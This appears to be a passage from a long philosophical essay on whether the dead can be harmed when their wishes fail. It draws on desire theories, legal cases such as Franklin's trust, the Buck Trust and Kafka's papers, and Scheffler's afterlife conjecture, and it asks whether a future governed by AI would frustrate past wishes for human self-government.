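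Pitcher's main example concerns the philosopher Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose a genetic condition made this inevitable and Berkeley died first. Pitcher thinks that Berkeley, while alive, already suffered the misfortune of having a son who was going to die young. This is persuasive, but partly because the condition existed in Berkeley's lifetime, whereas nothing in Zed's lifetime need have determined what the undertaker would do.

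Hauskeller's objection depends on this difference. If it is still open whether a philosopher's great book will survive him, then it isn't yet true that somebody will destroy it, and no present fact can constitute the harm. Heathwood answers that people who think the future is open can say that the wish becomes frustrated only when the event occurs. This may be strange, but it isn't backward causation. Boonin adds that Carol's affair is bad for Bob the moment it happens, however far away she is, even though no physical cause acts instantly at a distance. Timmerman suspects that this may be an argument against desire theories altogether, but agrees that either both cases succeed or neither does.

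It is harder to defend a claim about when a fulfilled wish benefits someone than a claim about how it does. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, argues that people can't receive a benefit until all the conditions for it have come about, just as a lecturer whose tenure the university will approve next month does not have tenure today. Choo also argues that people can't benefit from getting what they want at a time when they don't want it. If a wish disappears before it is fulfilled, no moment meets both requirements. Choo concludes that fulfilling such a wish never benefits the person who had it, living or dead, and that we need some other reason to respect the wishes of the dead. Dale Dorsey, for example, has appealed to friendship.

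Choo's argument is strong if every benefit must have a date. But we also judge lives as wholes, and those judgements are hard to date. Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, imagines that King Priam of Troy dies contented while the Greek fleet is still at sea. It seems wrong to say that all went well for him, since everything he had built was about to burn. Scarre admits that another case points the other way, that of a painter called Vin Gough who dies poor and miserable, convinced that he has failed, and later becomes famous. His fame seems to have done him no good. Scarre explains that a life can go well or badly both in how it feels and in what its efforts achieve. On his account, the painter's misery draws our attention to how his life felt, while Priam's ruined city draws it to what his efforts achieved.

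Hauskeller replies that on such a view no life is ever finished. The lost masterpiece might turn up two centuries later and make its author's life a success, until people forgot it again. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, describes a worse case. Rosa dies contented at a hundred with one weak wish left, that people who speak of her say only good things. Her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that denounces her every day for thousands of years. If each denunciation harms her a little, the total could eventually outweigh a century of happiness, and Kultgen thinks we should give up the idea of posthumous harm rather than accept this. A wish that humans always govern themselves raises the same problem if it fails again every year, but not if it fails once, when humans lose control permanently.

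### Wishes that people outgrow

If the burial can be bad for Zed because of a wish he no longer has, why isn't staying on the ground bad for Brandt's son?

The simplest answer is that a desire counts only if the person still has it at the time the desire is about. This rule, called concurrentism, easily handles the son's case, but it also gives no weight to the wishes of the dead. A wish about the year 2300 would not count, because everyone who has it today will be dead by then.

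A less drastic answer is to consider what the person wanted. Someone who wants a walk after dinner usually wants it only if they still feel like it then. This is a persistence-conditional desire, a desire for something later only if one still wants it at that time. If the person would rather stay in when the time comes, the desire lapses, and staying in neither satisfies nor frustrates it. The son's wish was presumably like this, but Zed's wasn't, because nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when dead. So we can ignore wishes that lapse and still give the wishes of the dead full weight.

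But suppose someone had asked the boy whether he wanted the ride even if he later lost interest, and he had said yes. His wish would then be as unconditional as Zed's, yet missing the ride still doesn't seem bad for him at fifty. Adults have unconditional wishes too. In *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, Asker (2024) mentions wanting to remain a Buddhist in old age whether or not one still wants to be one by then.

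Perhaps it matters how the wish ended. The son changed his mind, but Zed still wanted cremation when he died. On this view, a desire stops counting when the person abandons it, and dying doesn't count as abandoning it. Heathwood objects that we could ignore the son's wish even if he had lost it through a blow to the head. But in a case from Asker, Andy wants someone to read Maya Angelou's poem *Still I Rise* at his eightieth birthday party. After careful thought, he chooses her poem *On Aging* instead. Then a stroke leaves him unable to have wishes about things as complicated as poetry. It seems clear that his family should read *On Aging*, although he has lost that wish too.

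Both judgements seem right, and they may be compatible. At fifty the son can still say what he wants for his birthday, so we don't need to rely on what he wanted at six. Andy can't say what he wants, and neither can the dead, so their last considered wishes are the best guide we have.

A fourth answer accepts that missing the ride harms the son but places the harm in his childhood, where it no longer matters. People do care less about their own suffering once it is past. Parfit imagines a patient who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow, and who will remember neither. The patient would sensibly hope to have had the ten hours yesterday. But if past harms give nobody a reason to act, and the harm to Zed lies in his lifetime, then posthumous harm is real but never matters to any decision. Heathwood notes some ways to avoid this conclusion. The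 patient's indifference may not be reasonable for other people, or may be reasonable only about pain. Past harms might also matter less but still matter, so a dead person's wish would carry some reduced weight.

Luper (2005), in *Past Desires and the Dead*, denies that the inference from the son's case to Zed's is valid. Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and some readers have inferred that it doesn't matter how later events affect the desires of the dead. Luper argues that this inference depends on an ambiguity, and also doubts Parfit's original claim.

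### Boonin's solution and Asker's objection

Boonin's own example is Chris, who for years wants to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week beforehand his tastes change, and on the day his friends play him the easy listening he now wants. If his old wish was persistence-conditional, it has lapsed. If it was unconditional, Boonin holds that the easy listening makes the rest of Chris's life go better but, because it frustrates a wish he really had, makes his life as a whole go worse in one respect. Boonin thinks we can accept this once we notice that we were thinking only about the rest of his life.

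The lives of the dead are over, but those lives as wholes can still go better or worse, so the unconditional wishes of the dead count. How much they count is less clear. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, reads Boonin as neutral between a person's past, present and future desires, which suggests that older desires don't count for less. But Timmerman reports that Boonin also thinks we may be justified in favouring how a life goes from now on. If we may do that when the wishes of the dead conflict with those of the living, the wishes of the living will usually take priority.

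Asker objects that Boonin has solved only one version of the problem. Some people find it implausible that an abandoned wish counts at all, and distinguishing effects on a life as a whole from other effects doesn't address their doubt. Suppose that Alex changes his mind about the same two poems as Andy, but wants the poem read at his funeral. His family reads *On Aging*, his final choice. On Boonin's account, this frustrates one of Alex's wishes and satisfies another, and both affect only his life as a whole. The account therefore implies that if he wanted the two poems equally strongly, it makes no difference to his welfare which one his family reads, which is very hard to believe.

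Asker would rather change the principle, so that frustrating a desire harms the person who had it unless that person gives it up before the desired event is due. Similarly, an artist can release a gallery owner from a promise to show her work, and parents can cancel a will by making a new one. Boonin rejected Asker's condition as arbitrary, seeing no reason to treat a desire that someone gives up differently from one that someone loses involuntarily. But the promise and the will suggest a reason. A wish has a claim on us because it is the person's own, and she withdraws that claim by changing her mind but not by dying.

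Portmore raises a more practical worry. If Alex had changed his mind every week, the poem at his funeral would depend on which week he died, and a sudden infatuation could cancel a lifelong aim. Asker replies that the principle states only one way people can be harmed, and that we can also require the desire to be long-standing and stable. We then have a principled way to set aside what the dead gave up, give little weight to their passing whims, and respect what they wanted steadily to the end.

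### A wish from 1950

Edith, a hypothetical campaigner, died in 1950 after working for forty years for the independence of colonies. She wanted human beings to govern themselves permanently. She held this wish steadily until she died and sacrificed a lot for it, so it has as good a claim to count as any wish about humanity's future. If the comfortable future arrives, is it bad for Edith?

Edith's wish did not depend on her continuing to have it. "For good" covers centuries in which she knew she would not exist. Many of the desires that Bernard Williams called categorical, which don't assume that one will be alive, also extend past death. But her wish may have depended on what other people want. Someone who believes that nations should choose their own rulers might want people to govern themselves only for as long as they wish to. If people in the comfortable future no longer mind, Edith's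 wish may have lapsed rather than failed, at least if AI systems haven't shaped what those people want.

Asker thinks that only the desires people actually have, and the ways these actually change, affect how well their lives go. So we can't discount Edith's wish on the grounds that she would have changed her mind had she lived to see what AI can do. By the same reasoning, we can't credit her with a wish to keep machines out of government, because in 1950 she was thinking of kings, dictators and colonial governors and had no occasion to form such a wish.

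A wish can be frustrated in a way the person never foresaw. In Boonin's example, Alice wants her ashes scattered on top of her favourite mountain, but her husband flushes them down the toilet. This frustrates her wish even if she never thought about toilets. Alice's wish specified a place, though, and it is much less definite what Edith's wish required in a world where people still elect parliaments, no human master gives them orders, and AI systems make the decisions that matter. Edith never had to decide whether that would count as people governing themselves, and there may be no fact about which answer her wish committed her to.

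Her reasons for wanting self-government matter too. If she wanted it only because she thought rulers whom nobody can remove always become oppressors, then it was a means to freedom from oppression, which people in the comfortable future have. Desire theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake, although Boonin argues for counting means as well. But many opponents of empire wanted self-government even if it brought worse government. Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper in the Gold Coast had the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". If that was Edith's view, she had already considered and rejected something very like the comfortable future, and it hardly matters that she imagined the benevolent rulers as British officials.

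Some theorists would exclude ill-informed desires. Edith wasn't misinformed about AI, though, because she had no beliefs about it. We would have to guess what a woman born in the nineteenth century would have wanted after learning about decades of evidence about machines, and our guess might reflect our own attitudes more than hers.

A better reason to discount Edith's wish is that, despite saying "for good", she may have cared intensely about the next fifty years and only faintly about the year 2300. Scarre asks whether it would have been as bad for Priam if the Greeks had destroyed Troy a hundred years after his death, and thinks probably not, because Priam is unlikely to have cared as much about a Troy so far in the future. The discount depends on how much the person cared, not on the number of years. A poet who hopes for immortality may care more about having readers in two thousand years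 than in two hundred.

People persuaded by Choo that nothing after Edith's death can be bad for her can still accept the respect version, but it gives little support in her case. Nobody promised her anything about the twenty-third century, and none of her friends will be alive then to honor her wishes out of loyalty.

If Edith's wish counts, so do the wishes of many other dead people. Chan points out that the dead outnumber the living, so concern for them could come to outweigh concern for everyone now alive. The dead did not all want what Edith wanted. A colonial official who died in the same year, having given his whole career to the empire and hoping it would last for ever, has exactly the same kind of claim.

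## How law treats the wishes of the dead

Judges have been deciding for centuries which wishes of the dead to carry out, and for how long. If Edith or the colonial official had left a house to a niece, a court would have made sure that the niece got it, but no court would hear a complaint on their behalf that the world had failed to turn out as they hoped. An individualist may hope that judges' decisions show that societies already count preferences whose holders will never experience the result.

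### Wills, charities and time limits

Testamentary freedom is the power to decide who will own one's property after one's death. Creditors are paid first, and many countries reserve part of an estate for a spouse or children, but within those limits people can leave their money to almost anyone for any reason.

People do have to put their wishes in the right legal form. *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod* (Cohen, 2015) describes an Israeli case from the 1980s in which a woman killed herself and left a bundle of notes. In one she wrote that her husband, who had abused her, should not inherit. The judges accepted that the note was genuine and expressed her wishes, but a majority held that it was not a will because it had no signature or date, and the husband inherited.

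A will covers only what the testator owns, so it can't dispose of things the testator has already given away. A later will can replace an earlier one, and in Israel people can make this change even if they have promised not to.

The rule against perpetuities limits how far ahead an owner can control property through private gifts. Under the classic rule, a future gift is valid only if someone's right to it must become definite, if at all, within twenty-one years of the death of someone alive when the owner made the gift. A farmer can leave the farm to his daughter for life and then to those of her children who reach twenty-one, but he can't reserve it for descendants in the twenty-third century. Some legislatures have since relaxed the rule. England now allows 125 years, and several American states let private trusts last for centuries or forever.

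Charitable trusts, which hold property for a purpose that benefits the public, could always last for ever. Because circumstances change, courts can redirect them under the doctrine of cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, quotes the standard American statement of the doctrine, which sets two conditions:

1. The donor's particular purpose is, or has become, impossible, impracticable or illegal.
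2. The donor also had a more general intention to give the property to charity.

If both hold, the court applies the money to another charitable purpose within that general intention.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin made unusually precise plans for the distant future. In June 1789, in an addition to his will, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each city was to lend the money at 5 percent interest to married tradesmen under twenty-five who had served an apprenticeship and could find two respectable citizens to guarantee repayment.

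Franklin calculated that £1,000 lent at 5 percent compound interest would grow about 131-fold in a century, to £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges or baths, and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years. That would grow to £4,061,000, of which £1,061,000 would go to the city and £3 million to the state. Franklin didn't say how they should use it, "not presuming to carry my Views farther".

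The loans dwindled long before that. By 1836 Boston's managers had less than 6 percent of the fund out on loan, and they made no loans after 1886. Borrowers had trouble finding guarantors, and fewer young men were serving apprenticeships. In 1890 some of Franklin's descendants asked the courts to give them both funds. Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*, says they argued that English common law had no basis for such trusts. They lost in both cities, and the Philadelphia judge ruled that a charity may be perpetual. Boston used its first payout to build a technical school, and Andrew Carnegie gave an equal sum for it.

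By the 1950s the Boston fund was still growing but was little used. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the trust early and give its money, about $1.6 million, to the school, if the state's highest court agreed. A commission had argued that the country badly needed technicians for its scientific race with the Soviet Union.

In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused to end Franklin's trust early. The school's managers argued that the loans had been the whole point of the trust and that nobody could make them any more. The court replied that Franklin had also meant to make large gifts to people living one hundred and two hundred years after him, which was still possible even though the sums would fall far short of his estimate. It also held that only courts could decide whether a trust had served its purpose. In 1978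 the same court advised that a bill to give the fund to Boston University would be unconstitutional, because the legislature would be applying cy pres itself.

The school tried again when the two hundred years were up. In a second *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the court held that the trust had ended on June 30, 1991, and that the city and the state should distribute the remaining money, about $4.6 million. Schwartz reports that the school eventually received it, presumably because officials at the time chose to give it.

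Less money survived in Philadelphia, where officials had used some of it to cover public debt. Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, reported a final sum of about $520,000, while Schwartz gives $2 million. Woltman may have counted only the city's share under Franklin's plan, which was about 26 percent, or roughly $520,000 of the $2 million.

Franklin's wish to help young tradesmen set up in business failed after a century, but his wish to make a gift to people in 1991 was fulfilled, and they were free to decide how to use it. The 1993 opinion repeats the court's earlier reading of the will, that Franklin intended the city and state to choose the purposes in 1991. This is one reason the legislators of 1958 and 1977 could not choose those purposes in advance.

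### Beryl Buck and Marin County

Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left most of her estate to care for the needy in that county and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The estate included 69,156 shares in a small oil company, which the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company, and the shares brought in $253 million. Marin was then one of the richest counties in the United States.

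The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, also served four other counties. Like most community foundations, it could change a donor's purposes without going to court. Such foundations had adopted this power to escape the "dead hand" of donors whose instructions had gone out of date. But the foundation's committee could use it only by unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members voted to spend some of the money outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation asked a court to apply cy pres.

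The foundation argued that spending so much in a place as rich as Marin was inefficient, and that the restriction had therefore become "impracticable". It didn't claim that the county had run out of good causes. Its own director had written a year earlier that worthwhile requests from Marin came to more than the income available. According to Dale, almost all legal observers thought that inefficiency did not make a restriction "impracticable" under existing law.

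The trial began in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties. To show that spending in Marin was inefficient, the foundation called its own staff to explain why grants they had made there did less good than they might have. This infuriated the charities that had received the grants. In July the foundation gave up and resigned as trustee. Some of its allies persisted, so Thompson still had to decide the question, and in August he held that cy pres did not apply. The trust paid the lawyers more than $12 million, slightly more than the tax authorities had thought the shares were worth.

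Both sides claimed to know what Buck would have wanted. John Simon, a professor at Yale, called the rise in the shares' value a "posthumous surprise". He argued that foundations with that much to spend usually serve a wide area, and that it was fair to ask whether she would have wanted to be the one exception. Her lawyer, a neighbour and friend, was sure that she would have kept the money in Marin whatever the amount, and the judge agreed.

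The same question arose about Edith, who never considered government by machines, but it is easier to answer for Buck. Buck's lawyer recalled that she and her husband had thought the shares were worth much more than their market price and had told him to hold on to them. She had also signed five wills, each with the same restriction to Marin. Someone who had known her well could give evidence about what she thought, which nobody can do for most people who died with hopes about the distant future.

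Her instructions also allowed more than the dispute suggested, because they restricted where the trustees could spend the money but not who could benefit from it. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times article *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* reported that Thompson was hearing 21 proposals for projects that might benefit "all humankind". One result was an institute in Marin for research on ageing.

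### Kafka's letters

When Franz Kafka died in 1924, his friend Max Brod found two undated letters that Kafka had written to him but never sent. In one, Kafka asked him to burn all his manuscripts, diaries and letters unread. In the other, which Brod thought was earlier, Kafka spared six works, including *Metamorphosis*. Brod burned nothing and published *The Trial* the following year.

As Cohen explains, Kafka had studied law but did not put his request in a legally binding form. Brod already owned some of the manuscripts because Kafka had given them to him, so Kafka could no longer order their destruction, although as their author he still had a say over their publication. The others passed to Kafka's family, who approved of what Brod was doing.

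Brod had told Kafka that he would not burn anything, and reasoned that Kafka would have picked another executor if he had meant his work to be burned. Brod also thought that Kafka had written the letters in a period of self-hatred that lifted in his last year. Both reasons appeal to what Kafka really wanted. But Brod added that the quality of the work would have been reason enough on its own, which implies that he would have published it regardless of Kafka's wishes. The novelist Milan Kundera criticizes Brod severely for this, yet concedes that he too would have published the novels, though he would have admitted that he was breaking a moral law.

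The courts later had to decide what Brod himself had wanted. He had taken the papers to Palestine in 1939 and later gave them to his secretary, Esther Hoffe. In his will he asked that his literary estate go to a public library or archive after her death, unless she made other arrangements. In 1974 an Israeli judge ruled that she could treat the papers as her own while she lived, and in 1988 she sold the manuscript of *The Trial* for $2 million. After Hoffe died, a Tel Aviv court held in 2012 that Brod had never completed the gift, because he had kept the papers under his own control. The court ruled that they still belonged to his estate and should go to the National Library.

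Israel's Supreme Court reached the same result in August 2016. It explained, in a passage quoted by Brooklyn Law School Library, that Brod had wanted a suitable literary home for the papers, not the best price. The papers existed only because Brod had ignored Kafka's wishes, and judges had spent years trying to carry out Brod's. The National Library of Israel finished collecting the papers in 2019.

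A proper will might not have helped Kafka. Israeli law voids a will if carrying it out would be immoral, and Cohen asks whether destroying great literature on the author's orders would be immoral. American judges have sometimes refused to let executors destroy even ordinary property. In 1975 a Missouri court stopped an executor from following a dead woman's instruction to demolish her house in St Louis, which was in sound condition, because demolishing it would harm the neighbours and benefit nobody. She could have demolished the house herself while alive, just as Kafka burned some of his own work.

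### Bodies and likenesses

The law has been slower to enforce people's wishes about their bodies than their wishes about their houses, even though their claim over their bodies might seem stronger. In *Williams v Williams* (1882), an English judge held that people cannot dispose of their bodies by will, because nobody can own a corpse. Henry Crookenden had asked a friend to burn his body, but his family buried him. The friend had him dug up, took the body to Milan for cremation, and sued his executors for the cost, but lost. Zed, who wanted cremation and was buried, would have had no remedy in that court either.

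The law gives people more control over organ donation. Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, imagines a man called Antonio who has told his family all his life that he wants his body buried intact. When he dies, his wife authorizes the doctors to take his organs, reasoning that he no longer has any interests and other people need them. Most American states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act (2006), under which relatives cannot override an adult's recorded decision to donate or signed refusal. But a spoken refusal counts only if the person made it to at least two adults during a final illness or injury, so unless Antonio signed a refusal, his wife may be within her rights. In England, the law has presumed since 2020 that most adults consent unless they have said otherwise, although doctors still consult the family and rarely go ahead if it objects.

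Some legislatures have recently extended this kind of control to digital replicas of the dead. Under a 2024 California statute, anyone who uses a replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in a film or recording without permission can owe at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. The protection lasts seventy years after death, but it applies only if the person's name, voice or likeness had commercial value. Permission comes from whoever holds the rights, often a relative, who may approve a replica that the dead person would have hated. If the dead person left the rights to nobody and has no surviving close family, the rights lapse. These rights therefore look more like an inheritance than a way of respecting what the dead wanted.

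### What the courts leave out

Judges mostly enforce wishes about things the dead person controlled, such as money, papers or a body. *The vulnerability of the dead* discusses someone who makes saving Venice a major goal of her life. If she left money to a fund for Venice, a court would make sure the fund received it. But if the city sank anyway, nobody would have violated any of her rights.

Attempts to use a will to change how other people live have often failed. George Bernard Shaw, who died in 1950, left money to promote a new English alphabet with at least forty letters. In 1957 an English judge held the trust invalid because promoting an alphabet was not a charitable purpose and, since the trust was for a purpose and not for any person, nobody could enforce it. English courts have also long refused to treat campaigns to change the law as charitable, because judges can't tell whether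 a change would benefit the public. So Edith could have left her savings to a society that campaigned for independence, but not to a perpetual charitable trust set up to do the same.

How long a wish remains binding also has little to do with how much it mattered to the person who had it. A farmer may care far more about keeping land in the family than a rich donor cares about a scholarship fund, yet under the classic rule only the farmer's control expires. This difference makes sense if judges let the dead control property for a long time only when the public benefits. It would be hard to explain if the law's purpose were to protect the interests of the dead.

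### For the dead or for the living

Joel Feinberg thought that carrying out the wishes of the dead protects interests they had while alive, which can outlast them much as an estate can have debts to collect. Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, objects that executors eventually close an estate, whereas there is no procedure for closing a dead person's interests. Ott imagines Mrs White, who gave much of her working life to a small laundromat. After her death, her best customer, who knows nothing about her hopes for the business, switches to a nearer laundromat, and hers fails partly as a result. If her interest in the business survives her, the customer has harmed her by switching, and because there are so many dead people, almost anything we do must harm some of them.

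Courts avoid these problems because they ignore nearly all such interests, but they ignore most interests of the living too. If the customer had left while Mrs White was alive, her business would still have suffered, but she would have had no claim against him. Lawyers don't treat every setback to an interest as an injury, so the dead could have interests even though courts protect few of their wishes.

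Ernest Partridge, who denied that the dead have interests, explained wills by the interests of the living. As Dees summarizes the argument, people want to protect their families' future after they die, so they support a practice that honors everyone's wishes. When an executor carries out a will, the practice benefits the living, who can expect others to carry out their own wills.

This explains the Israeli woman's case better than Feinberg's view does. The judges had no doubt about what she wanted, so they had good reason to enforce the note if they cared mainly about her interests. Wanting to give everyone clear rules was a reason not to enforce it. Although strict formal requirements didn't help her, a defender of Feinberg could answer that they usually protect the dead too, by making forgery harder.

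Enforcing donors' wishes may also encourage people to give to charity. During the Buck dispute, many commentators worried that breaking one donor's restrictions would discourage others from giving. This is plausible, but Dale knew of no data on whether it happens and suggested looking at Britain, which widened its version of cy pres in 1960.

Dees raises two objections to explanations like Partridge's. The first is that if the dead have no interests, we should tell people so instead of maintaining institutions that support their illusions. This isn't convincing, because a woman who leaves her house to her daughter need not imagine that she will benefit. She wants her daughter to have the house, and the will brings that about.

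The other objection is that some wrongs to the dead don't disturb anyone's expectations. Dees describes Tyrone, who had been unenthusiastic about having children and dies in a car accident at twenty-seven. His mother orders doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can pay a woman to bear her grandchild. Almost nobody has thought about such cases, so there is no public confidence to protect, yet she still seems to have wronged Tyrone by not respecting his attitude. Partridge's defenders could reply that expectations would form once people heard about the case, but that would explain why other people might be alarmed, not why she seems to have wronged him.

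Promises raise a similar problem. Suppose Susie promises Jane that she will read a poem at Jane's funeral. Ott thinks that once Jane is dead, Susie no longer has to keep the promise. Ott compares this with promising to mow Ahmed's lawn all summer, a promise that lapses if he sells the house in June. But the cases differ because Ahmed chose to sell, while Jane did not choose to stop caring about the poem. She also asked for the promise knowing that she would be dead when Susie had to keep it.

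Judges work hard to find out what the dead intended, but this does little to support Feinberg, because lawyers look for the intention behind a document when its author had the authority to decide something. Most of the 1993 Franklin opinion, for example, is about what the Massachusetts legislature intended in 1958, and nobody thinks that legislature still has interests. Similarly, an executor need not ask whether a bequest makes the dead person's life go better.

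Legal practice is therefore closer to the respect version of the individualist's argument than to the welfare version, and it is compatible with either view about whether the dead have interests. But it supports much less than the individualist's proposal requires. Franklin could provide for Boston in 1991 because he owned the £1,000 he left and the town agreed to take it. Edith had no comparable authority over whether people in 2300 govern themselves, however much she wanted them to.

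## A world that ends thirty days after your death

Edith died long before anything could frustrate her wish, so an individualist who wants to count it has to believe that the dead can be harmed. But the living may also have a stake in what happens after they die. Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife*, two lectures that became the core of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), that much of what people do matters to them only because they expect humanity to go on. By "the afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death.

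### The asteroid and the last generation

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal life span, and that thirty days after your death a giant asteroid would destroy the earth. Scheffler thinks most people would be dismayed, and many would lose interest in some of what they were doing. He doubts that many would be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to see it, or would calculate whether an end to torture and oppression made up for an end to love and friendship.

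A project is especially vulnerable if it probably won't succeed for a long time, or if its value comes from benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable on both counts. Scheffler thinks people might also see less point in writing books for later readers, keeping up a religious or national tradition, or having children.

The asteroid would also kill any friends and children who outlived you, and that alone could explain the dismay. So Scheffler adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last human birth. Everyone in this infertile world, including the people you love, can live as long as they would have anyway. The only people missing are those who would have been born, and they are nobody in particular. If the prospect is still horrifying, the horror can't be grief for particular loved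 ones. Scheffler concedes that people might still mourn for their nation or their church, which would end sooner than they had hoped.

James's characters sink into apathy, and even sex and good food lose their appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on all of this. What he calls the afterlife conjecture is the assumption that people in an infertile world would:

1. lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities;
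2. stop seeing reasons to engage in many familiar pursuits;
3. become emotionally detached from many of those activities and pursuits.

The conjecture covers many activities but not all of them. People would still want relief from severe pain, and Scheffler expects friendship to remain important to them. A game of Monopoly would be no more pointless than before, since nobody thought its hotels mattered outside the game.

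### Wishes that don't need their owner

If people wanted things only for as long as they were alive, they ought to be indifferent to the asteroid. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from categorical desires, which are not. Gorman (2016) gives two examples of conditional desires: wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, and wanting to eat whenever one is hungry. Neither gives anyone a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel does, because the writer's desire isn't conditional on her being alive, and she has to stay alive to fulfill it.

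Some categorical desires, like the novelist's, need their owner to be present, but others do not. The difference matters for wishes about humanity's future.

| Wish | Does it assume that the person is alive? | Could humanity's loss of control after the person's death frustrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| To have a vote that counts in 2080, if still alive | Yes | No, because the wish lapses at death |
| To live to see free elections on Mars | No | No, because death has already frustrated it |
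| For people in 2300 to govern themselves | No | Yes |

Only a wish like the one about 2300 gives people a stake in what happens to humanity after they die. Someone who wants to see elections on Mars but dies in 2070, before any are held, will never see them, whatever happens later. People alive when humanity loses its say can also complain that their votes no longer count, but that complaint applies only to their own lifetimes.

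This puts the individualist in an awkward position, because the wishes that later events can frustrate are exactly the ones that Overvold's rule excludes. (A categorical desire can also be persistence-conditional, like the boy's wish for a roller-coaster ride, but few people want humanity to survive only for as long as they go on wanting it.)

### Wanting a future and needing one

Scheffler makes two claims that have different consequences for individualism. The preference claim is that people want humanity to continue, and not just as a means to something else. The dependence claim is that the value of much of what people do now depends on humanity continuing.

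Scheffler supports the preference claim with a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human being left. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but mostly because he thinks a life without other people would hardly be worth living. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a better test, in which you can live to old age but humanity perishes when you do. If you would still choose to die sooner, a wish to avoid loneliness can't fully explain your choice.

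Under the preference claim, the individualist still faces the earlier difficulties about strangers and the dead. The dependence claim largely avoids them. If a cancer researcher's work is pointless because there will be no patients, something is wrong with her life while she is living it, so her interest in the patients' existence is not posthumous. That interest also concerns her own life and not only strangers, because she wants her work to be worth doing, which is a wish about her own life even on Parfit's restrictive Success Theory.

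What exactly depends on the future, though? Scheffler distinguishes three theses:

- **Attitudinal:** if people lost confidence that humanity would continue, many things would matter less to them.
- **Evaluative:** those things are valuable only if humanity does continue.
- **Justificatory:** people have good reason to care about those things only if humanity does continue.

The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, which even a hedonist can accept. But Scheffler also imagines an all-powerful being who offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them believe humanity has one. He thinks people would not regard the two offers as equally good, and infers that they tacitly accept the other two theses.

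They might be mistaken. Scheffler finds it hard to believe that cancer research would keep its value if humanity were about to disappear, but he is less sure about a historian's work on the Bulgarian army. And even if the research loses its value, concluding that the researcher is worse off requires a further premise. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman states this premise as the principle that engaging in meaningful projects increases one's total well-being, and calls it controversial. A preference theorist can defend a version of it fairly easily, though, since most people want their work to be worthwhile.

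### Do strangers matter more than we do?

Much of the debate has been about Scheffler's bolder claim that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He notes that everyone now alive will soon be dead and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, whereas the end of births would be a catastrophe. He concludes that people's egoism has limits.

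Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, whose comments appear in the same book, objected to the word "egoism". Mark Johnston explains in his Boston Review piece that they thought Scheffler had found a self-regarding reason to want humanity to last, since its end would undermine one's own ability to live a life with any point. Scheffler replied that the word doesn't matter much. But an individualist should welcome the objection, because the proposal needs a self-regarding reason.

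The comparison is also doubtful. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, gives the example of a traveller who crosses a desert with no water, only a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Losing either kind of fruit would do little harm as long as the other remained, but losing both would be fatal. Similarly, people in James's novel face their own deaths and the absence of successors together, so we can't infer from their despair which is worse. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, adds that people's projects are already adapted to mortality. A fair comparison would involve immortals who suddenly learned that they would die, and their projects might collapse too.

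These are good objections to the comparison, but the individualist doesn't need it. Humanity's future can matter a great deal to people without mattering more than their own lives.

Johnston's more damaging objection is that if people need humanity to continue for their own work to have a point, a few more generations may be enough. The cancer researcher needs patients over the next century or so, not in the year 5000. So the dependence claim gives living people an interest in the fairly near future, but concern for the far future has to rest on the preference claim or on plain benevolence.

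### A condition is not always a concern

Johnston also warns against inferring that something matters to people because their lives would have no value without it. The Big Bang is a necessary condition of everything anyone cares about, but nobody worries about it. Scheffler had already considered a similar objection about oxygen. He answered that a lack of oxygen would stop things from mattering by killing us, whereas people would regard the coming end of humanity as a *reason* to care less about other things. He added that humanity's survival, unlike oxygen, also matters to people in its own right. This last point relies on the preference claim, so the dependence claim isn't quite as independent of the preference claim as it first seems.

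Johnston's best-known objection is that Scheffler's view threatens to make human life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation's returns come from the next. If people can live valuable lives only when valuable lives come after theirs, the last generation's lives have no value. Their parents' lives then have no value either, and so on back to the first generation. Since humanity will end some day, it would follow that nobody has ever lived a valuable life.

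This refutes the view that the value of our lives depends entirely on the future, which Scheffler sometimes seems to hold. The afterlife conjecture is less vulnerable. If the last generation loses cancer research but keeps friendship and relief from pain, its members can still live lives with some value. Their parents' cancer research had a point too, because it helped them. The loss is greatest for the last generation and need not extend to every earlier one.

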